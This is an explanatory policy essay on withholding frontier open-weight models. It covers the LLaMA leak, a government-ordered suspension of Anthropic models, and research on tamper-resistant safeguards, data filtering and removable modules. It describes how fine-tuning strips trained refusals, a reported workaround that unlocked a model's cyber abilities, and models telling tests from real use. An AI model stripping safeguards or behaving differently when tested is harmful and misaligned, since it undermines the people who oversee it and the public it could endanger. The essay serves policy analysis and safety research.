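# Withholding Open AI Weights: Irreversibility, Delay and the Rival-State Objection

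## What are open weights, and why do some people want to withhold them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use these closed models only through an app or a programming interface. For the most capable models, the choice has become a question of public safety as well as business, because such models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and because a developer cannot take back a model once it has published the weights.

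People who want these weights withheld base their case on that last fact. The main reply is that withholding only causes a delay, since another developer, quite possibly in China, will soon have a model as good and may publish it. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 and, as GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported, the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

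### Weights, training and safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Developers set the weights by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

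Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Nearly all the expense is in training, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model, and it takes much less data and computing power than the original training. It can add skills or change the model's behaviour. Developers use it to make the raw network into a useful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, whether to adapt it to a minority language or to remove the refusals. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities at lower cost. It requires only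 the older model's outputs, so it also works on closed models.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a download does not include the safeguards that belong to the service around the model, which are filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and bans on particular users.

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given time. It keeps rising, so a model at the frontier in spring may be unremarkable by winter. Open-weight models have mostly lagged behind closed ones, currently by months.

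An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Licences also differ. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that sell models as a service and take in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. These differences matter little for the argument about safety, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

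### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, quickly tighten a filter, investigate abuse or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these powers and note that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Access to closed models ranges from a simple chat app to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public download, because the developer keeps some operational control until then.

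The strongest of these powers was used in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and it disputed the grounds for the order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer, which it announced that day it was doing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, which shows that the withdrawal of a closed model can easily be reversed.

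On the day Kimi K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. An order to its developer, Moonshot, to shut down its own service would have left the other hosts and every private copy running.

The host of a closed model can also correct a flaw for all users at once, while a developer that has published weights can only release a corrected version and leave users to decide whether to adopt it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the public risk comes from outsiders being able to "possess" the model, because they can alter it privately and keep using an old version after the developer has discovered a serious vulnerability.

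### What open weights are good for

Many of those who worry about releasing the weights of the most capable models still value open weights in general. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Toh and Jain would keep weights open for models built for teaching and for some research models.

Privacy is the most obvious benefit of open weights. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so its confidential records never reach an outside company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya counts analysis of sensitive data and regulated professional work among the legitimate uses of open models. A local model can also run without an internet connection.

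Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best of them at 60 per cent of the price of the leading closed model, for slightly lower scores. The weights are free to download, but the largest models need expensive hardware to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors, and Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights. Most users of the largest open models will therefore rent them from a hosting company, though they can choose among several.

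Researchers need weights for work they cannot do through a chat window, such as tracing how a network arrives at an answer. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's statements about its model, and let groups that could never afford to train a leading model build on one.

Open weights also let users avoid depending on a single supplier. When Anthropic retired two older Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working, as aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes. Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* defends open weights by arguing that they end a dependency that lets one government switch off another country's capability overnight. The shutdown of 12 June fits that description closely. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also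 cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with an open Chinese model from Z.ai. According to Tech Brew, the company found that safety restrictions made closed frontier models less useful for the job.

### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding is the old one about the genie that will not go back into the bottle. Laid out in steps, it runs:

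1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Dangerous abilities may come to light only after release.
3. Safeguards do not survive release, because people who have the weights can remove them.
4. Withholding the weights keeps the capability from at least some of the people who would misuse it.
5. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the mistake to avoid is the one that nobody can correct.
6. So developers should withhold the weights of their most capable models when in doubt.

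The first step of the argument is that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some publishers of open weights accept this asymmetry. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point it out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and several of them work at Z.ai, which publishes its own weights. A cautious developer preserves option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

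The step about late discovery rests on the limits of testing. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also cites Anthropic's admission that month that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no danger.

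Safeguards such as filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Toh and Jain conclude from this that a developer's safety results describe the model it tested and are a poor guide to the modified versions others will make.

Withholding weights keeps a capability from would-be misusers only if two conditions hold. The closed model's safeguards must work reasonably well, though Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a method that broadly defeats them eventually. The misusers must also have no comparable model to use instead, which is the condition the rival-state objection disputes.

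### The objection

In the same form, the objection runs:

1. Other developers will soon reach the same capability, whatever any one developer withholds.
2. One of them, in a rival state, may publish its weights.
3. People who would have misused the withheld model will then use the published one.
4. Until then, everybody else goes without the benefits of release.
5. A precaution that has a real cost and prevents no harm is not worth taking.
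6. So withholding forfeits the benefits and prevents nothing.

*Moonshot's Red Queen*, written by the newsletter author mtslive after the launch of Kimi K3, argues that leading developers can no longer assume that a capability they hold back will be available to no one. It quotes Anthropic's April 2026 forecast that capabilities like those of its Mythos model would soon spread. Events seemed to bear this out. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that only ten weeks before K3 appeared, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

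Economists would call the published model in the third step a substitute, because it is another model good enough for the same use. If a substitute already exists, a further release may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that from existing models and tools.

The objection could name any other developer instead of a rival state. The obvious answer to that simpler version is to make every developer hold back, but a government can attempt this only with companies under its own law. Naming a rival state therefore makes the objection harder to answer, and it also adds a national stake. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred companies, warns that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas.

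Some people take the objection further and conclude that developers should also relax the safeguards on their closed models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz mocks this as answering an escaped genie by releasing a bigger one. Someone could accept the objection about weights without accepting this conclusion, which is about how to run a closed model.

### Which steps are factual

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They could accept the first three steps of the case for withholding and still object. The two sides disagree directly about whether withholding weights keeps the capability from anyone who would misuse it, and for how long.

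That is a factual question, and so are most of the others: whether anyone can recall a model, how often dangers are discovered late, whether safeguards can survive release, how good a substitute is, and what users lose while they wait. Two of the factual questions require forecasts about whether other developers will catch up with the next frontier model and whether a rival state would let its companies publish one. Nobody can observe either today, so the evidence has to come from past trends and motives.

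The fifth step in each list is a value judgement. One is that errors that can't be corrected deserve special weight, and the other is that a precaution should be judged by its drawbacks and the harm it prevents. Words like "soon" and "nothing" also involve value judgements. A delay of four months is a measurement, but calling it nothing is a judgement about how much protection during those months is worth, and to whom.

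No single company can control who uses an open-weight model or how. Toh and Jain treat this as the central defect of publishing frontier weights, while supporters see it as the strength of open weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

How much doubt should count as "in doubt" is a similar judgement, and the proposals differ widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would restrict or withhold weights where there are credible threats of misuse. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and rejects a blanket ban on open weights. The Microsoft letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves the burden of proof with those who would restrict a model. Toh and Jain put that burden on the developer. Until the developer has shown that a model is safe, they would give it the narrowest access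 its tier allows or move it provisionally to a stricter tier.

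## Can released weights be recalled or made safe afterwards?

People who call a release of weights irreversible may mean that nobody can delete every copy, that nobody can control how people use the copies, that the safeguards will not last, or that the danger will persist. These are separate claims, and some are better supported than others. The best evidence about deleting copies comes from a model that its developer tried to recall.

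### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

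On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies of the model, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March it sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a notice claiming copyright infringement over a script called llama-dl, which downloaded the weights from another server (Meta, 2023). So many people had already copied the script that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders.

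None of this got the model back. That month CyberScoop found it easily available through various torrents, and someone had asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on one's own computer. Its maintainers were still issuing new versions in November 2026. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA at modest cost to make Alpaca, which came close to one of OpenAI's commercial models.

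LLaMA was in some respects an easy case for recall, because Meta had given the weights to a limited group, it acted within three days, and the big sites cooperated. A developer that publishes on purpose puts the file on those sites itself, and people may download it thousands of times before the developer changes its mind. We can't tell from LLaMA what a longer campaign would have achieved, because in July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for many commercial uses. After that, it had little reason to keep trying to remove the old one. Nobody knows how many copies of LLaMA exist, since the 403 repositories held a download script and copies on disconnected hard drives can't be counted.

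Altered versions make copies of a released model harder to find, because a fine-tuned model is a new file, often with a new name. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for more safety testing. Tse and colleagues point out that only one person needs to do this work, since others can download the altered version. Hugging Face could remove such versions from its site, but not from the computers of people who already have them.

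### What licences and takedowns can reach

A licence binds those who have something to lose by breaking it, such as a company with customers and a legal department, but it is much weaker against anyone else. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, similarly argues that the proposed bans on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

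Takedown notices also depend on copyright, which may not cover a file of numbers that an algorithm produced from other people's text. Sites such as GitHub do not try to settle that question. GitHub tells complainants that it exercises little discretion and that, if the user files a counter-notice, it will restore the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant has gone to court. A court order would carry more force, but a court can order a company or person to delete a copy only if it knows who they are.

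Removing weights from the main sites may well reduce casual use. Many people won't bother with a file they can't find easily, and most users of a very large model need a hosting company willing to run it. Removal will have the least effect on the people advocates of withholding worry about most, because they have a strong motive to look elsewhere and no reputation to protect.

### A closed model that was withdrawn and came back

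The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 went very differently. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government measures, lists the American order as in force from 12 June and revoked on 30 June, and Anthropic's announcements match.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The shutdown that followed affected a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

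Access then returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the government would let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed off. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Three days later the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to safeguards Anthropic had since added. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions that the company promised to look for security risks and address them proactively.

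It is disputed whether the order was justified. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not have to settle this before acting. If the order was a mistake, customers lost eighteen days of service, which is a real but temporary harm. Had the weights been published, there would have been no comparable service to switch off while the two sides argued.

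Withdrawing a closed model does not undo everything either. Disabling Fable did not delete the code or lists of software flaws that users had already obtained from it. A developer can also withdraw a closed model only while the weights stay on its own machines, and LLaMA's weights leaked even though access to them was restricted.

### Why trained refusals come off

Refusals are a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public, because the model may still contain the answers it refuses to give. Fine-tuning usually changes behaviour only superficially and leaves the underlying abilities intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to build more durable protections and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. A step is one small adjustment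 of the weights, and large training runs take many thousands. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on ordinary data.

Tamper-resistant training aims to stop later fine-tuning from restoring an unwanted ability. Its record so far is poor. One of the best-known methods, TAR, held up poorly against fine-tuning in other researchers' tests, and it also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They instead tested circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that harmful material no longer produces the internal activity it normally would. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text weakened that protection.

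*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tamper resistance as a research goal. A developer deciding today whether to publish a dangerous model could not rely on such resistance.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights each. Their filter worked in two stages:

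1. A program searched every training document for words on a list of terms related to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether each document really concerned the dangerous subject or was ordinary biology.

The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. They tested the models with exam questions about dual-use biology, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did badly on these questions but did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

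Then the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the other protections. Harmless fine-tuning, which had weakened circuit breaking, did not affect the filtered models.

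This is the strongest published result for a safeguard that survives release, but 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model could continue for longer at little extra cost. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find suitable training material. The exam questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. If they are right, filtering hinders a lone novice much more than it hinders a state programme with its own biologists.

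A filtered model can also use information it is given. When the researchers supplied the relevant passage, their filtered models could answer questions about it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. This weakness matters less if the attacker could have read the documents unaided than if the model can find them and explain how they fit together.

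The models in the experiment were also small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The closest thing to a larger-scale test is gpt-oss. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the model's training data. Yet when OpenAI assessed the model's resistance to tampering, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, according to Zhang. Either the filter was lighter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or filtering does less for a stronger model. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers publish so little about their training data.

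Filtering also seems to work better on some dangers than on others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that the filtering did not consistently protect against fine-tuning. Filtering can keep a scientific fact out of a model's training data, but a model can easily pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text. Cyberattack skills also look hard to filter out. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability whether one means to fix the flaw or exploit it, so removing that ability would make the model a worse programmer.

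### Removable modules

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public has to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way around this. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for every sensitive subject, and the developer labels the training text by subject. When the network trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time (half, in the main experiment). The modules for other subjects do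 not change. Much of what the network learns about virology is therefore stored in the virology module, and the developer can remove it by deleting that module. A company could keep the complete model on its own servers and publish the weights without the sensitive modules.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. They scored the models by "compute ratio". A model that scores 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model would after 60 per cent of its training. A score of 1 means the method has removed nothing, and 0 would mean complete removal.

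GRAM did about as well as filtering on all four subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM did better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects (lower is better) against 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabelled virology papers through as general text. This may matter a good deal in practice, since nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

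But 0.60 is well above zero. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which help them predict text on any subject. Consistent with this, scores on the removed subjects fell as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, they ran the two largest sizes only once each, and 5 billion weights is less than a five-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. They also tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the removed ability.

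Another gap is that Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how much help the models could give someone. They do not know whether the later training that turns a raw network into an assistant would blur the separation between the modules. They accept that clean removal may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Amodei mentions the work as promising, though the researchers call it preliminary and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. A reader of their announcement on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility, in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

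### What happens to released weights over time

Even without a recall, a released model loses some of its importance over time. In early 2023, the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Nobody planning a cyberattack in 2026 would choose it, because far better models are free to download. This is only partly reassuring, because the stronger open-weight models that made LLaMA obsolete also increased the abilities available to the public.

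Obsolescence also reduces some dangers more than others. An old model that is good at finding the software flaws of its day will find fewer once defenders have fixed them. Viruses can't be patched like software, so if a model could really guide someone through making a biological weapon, its instructions would be about as useful ten years later, even if newer models were much more capable.

Tse and colleagues argue that size also limits misuse, because the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. That is fair for running thousands of automated attacks at once, but someone who wants one set of instructions and some help when an experiment fails needs very little computing power and can rent it.

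The hardware barrier also gets lower with time. Software such as llama.cpp lets people run models on cheaper machines, and developers keep fitting the same ability into fewer weights. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the new Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion and was nine months old. In November 2026 Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. A model's size therefore offers only temporary protection against what it can do, because smaller successors can match its abilities, even though they don't make the original file easier to run.

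Released weights can also become more capable after release. When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it was not a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. In February 2025 researchers published s1, a set of about a thousand worked examples of such reasoning. Fine-tuning on a set that small takes little compute and can turn an older model into a reasoning model. Anyone who had kept the Llama weights could then add an ability that Meta could not have tested for before release. Search tools can have a similar effect by supplying facts that a model never learned.

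A developer can account for some of this before release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than other models already available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Such a test covers only the methods that exist when the developer runs it, so it is likely to underestimate the danger of a model that people will go on improving for years. There must be some limit to what they can add, though, since further training has not turned the original LLaMA into a frontier model.

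### How much of the claim is strictly true

Once many people have downloaded a model, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction or stop using an old version. This part of the claim is strictly true, and better safeguards would not change it, because other people have the file. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all the value of being able to withdraw them later.

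For practical purposes, trained refusals do not survive a model's release, but this is not true of every safeguard. Filtering training data can make a missing ability harder to restore, at least in small models and for knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest. Nobody has shown that it can do so in frontier models or for cyberattack skills. Some released models can therefore be made safer, but it would be wrong to publish a dangerous one today in the expectation that its safeguards will hold.

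The danger from released weights may be temporary, even though the release is irreversible. The weights may become harmless if defenders fix the weaknesses the model could be used to attack. They may also become more dangerous for a while as people find better ways to use them. Neither the developer nor a government will have much control over which happens first.

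## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

Nobody can recall published weights, but that alone does not settle whether a developer should withhold them. Many sensible decisions are irreversible, and people go without the model while they wait. Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If planners leave a forest standing, they can still build the road later, but they can't put the forest back once they cut it down. Henry proved that if planners replace uncertain future benefits with their averages, they will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*,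 reached a similar result.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period, by which time everyone knows what each use is worth. A simple way to value leaving it alone is to work out the average future benefit of each use and take the larger average. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts did exactly this. But an owner who waits will choose after learning the facts, so the right figure is the average of whatever turns out to be the better use each time. If D and P are the uncertain future benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the average, the simple method misses this much:

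E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The difference, called the option value of waiting, is never negative. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, and many economists call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea that does. The OECD notes that it arises only when a decision is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more.

### Two periods, with and without recall

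The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a developer has finished one that people could use for two periods. Publishing the weights yields a benefit b in each period. With probability p the model proves harmful, and it then does the public harm h, which is greater than b, in each period it is in circulation. If the developer waits one period, it learns whether the model is harmful and publishes it only if it is not.

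Publishing at once is worth 2b − 2ph on average. Waiting yields nothing in the first period and b in the second if the model is harmless, so it is worth (1 − p)b on average. Waiting is therefore better when h/b is greater than (1 + p)/(2p).

If the developer could recall the model, it could publish at once and withdraw the model after one period if it proved harmful. The second period would then be worth (1 − p)b whether or not the developer had waited, so the decision would depend only on the first. Waiting would be better only if the expected harm in that period exceeded the benefit, that is, if h/b > 1/p.

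With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the thresholds are 5.5 without recall and 10 with it. Setting b at 1 gives these average values:

| Harm per period (h) | Publish now, no recall | Publish now, recall possible | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Irreversibility changes the decision when h is 7. Publishing at once is worth 0.6, so someone who compared it only with never publishing would go ahead. Someone who treated waiting as the same gamble taken one period later would also go ahead, because they would value waiting at only 0.3. Waiting is actually worth 0.9, because the developer will know by then whether to publish. The difference of 0.6 between these two values of waiting is the option value. When h is 3, however, the developer should publish at once, even though it can never take the model back.

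The threshold without recall depends on how long the danger lasts compared with the wait. If the model stays in use for ten periods instead of two, and a harmful one stays dangerous throughout, this threshold falls from 5.5 to 1.9, while the threshold with recall remains 10. A short delay is therefore easiest to justify for dangers that persist, such as help with biological weapons, and harder to justify for software flaws that defenders will soon fix.

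Nobody knows p or h for a real frontier model, so a developer can't use the example to decide what to do. The example also leaves out other developers, whose releases could change what a developer gains or prevents by waiting.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

The example assumes that one period of waiting reveals everything. Fisher says that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Suppose instead that tests catch a harmful model with probability q and never raise a false alarm. The threshold becomes (1 + pq)/(p(1 + q)). With p still at 0.1, the threshold rises from 5.5 to 7 if tests catch half of harmful models, and to 10 if they catch none, in which case waiting beats publishing only if the model was not worth publishing at all.

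Tests can show a lot about what a model can do now, but much less about how many people will try to misuse it or what they will later add to it.

Limited use outside the laboratory can fill some of the gap. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that one Firefox release included fixes for 271 bugs the model had found. By late May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched only 97 of them. Most of the flaws were not working exploits, but a set of exam questions could hardly have revealed how slowly maintainers would be able to respond.

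Waiting may not teach regulators about the important harms, because these may appear only when large numbers of people use a model. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms only through use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. But Gans also finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible, and publishing weights is irreversible.

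A closed launch avoids this difficulty. The developer can put the model into wide use, see what goes wrong, withdraw it if necessary, and still publish the weights later. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar policy. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a trial in a controlled setting, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

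Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time, as when a side effect takes years to appear. They also assume that a company may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to others. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is for the regulator to cap how far the company can scale the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives.

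Publishing a model's weights extends access from a few people to everyone in one step, so it is hard to limit how fast access spreads. With a closed model, the developer can widen access gradually. This research therefore supports a closed launch before an open one much more strongly than it supports keeping a model from the public altogether.

A closed service can't show what people would do with the weights. Outside researchers could study that without a public release. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that developers give them direct access to the model's internals. He accepts that the weights could leak this way, as LLaMA's did, and warns against repeating that.

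### Losses from withholding that also last

So far, the only loss from waiting has been the benefits of one period, but the loss could be greater. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as can the damage it is meant to prevent. If withholding a model does lasting damage, the asymmetry between publishing and waiting is smaller than it looks.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) sees lasting damage in dependence on a few firms. Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to run public policy at the AI company Stability AI, fears a "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools that they can't inspect or adapt. Once an economy relies on a few suppliers, a later release of weights may not free it. Brooks accepts that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but he thinks the evidence of catastrophic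 risk is too weak to justify this dependence.

Developers can also lose users to competitors. By the time Brooks wrote, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who made one of these versions would have to redo that work to switch to another model. According to MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 open models found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

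The example can also include a lasting loss caused by waiting. If that loss is worth half of one period's benefit, the threshold in the two-period case rises from 5.5 to 8. If it is worth 0.9 of a period's benefit, it cancels the developer's whole expected gain from waiting, and the threshold returns to 10.

The size of the loss probably depends on how long the developer withholds the weights. The shift to Chinese models suggests that users of open models can change suppliers fairly quickly, so a developer that publishes a few months late may win many of them back. Brooks is concerned about a permanent gap, with open models always kept behind closed ones. Such a gap could well create lasting dependence, and an argument for delaying one model is not enough to justify it.

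The example also assumes that closed models do no harm while their weights are withheld, which understates the harm they can do. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Microsoft letter, whose signatories object that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Only the extra harm from publishing should count towards h.

### How long to wait

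There is always more to learn about a model, since somebody may devise a better test or a new method of fine-tuning next year. Published weights can't be recalled, but neither can a scientific paper. If the chance of learning more were enough to justify waiting, no developer would ever publish a model and no scientist would ever publish a paper.

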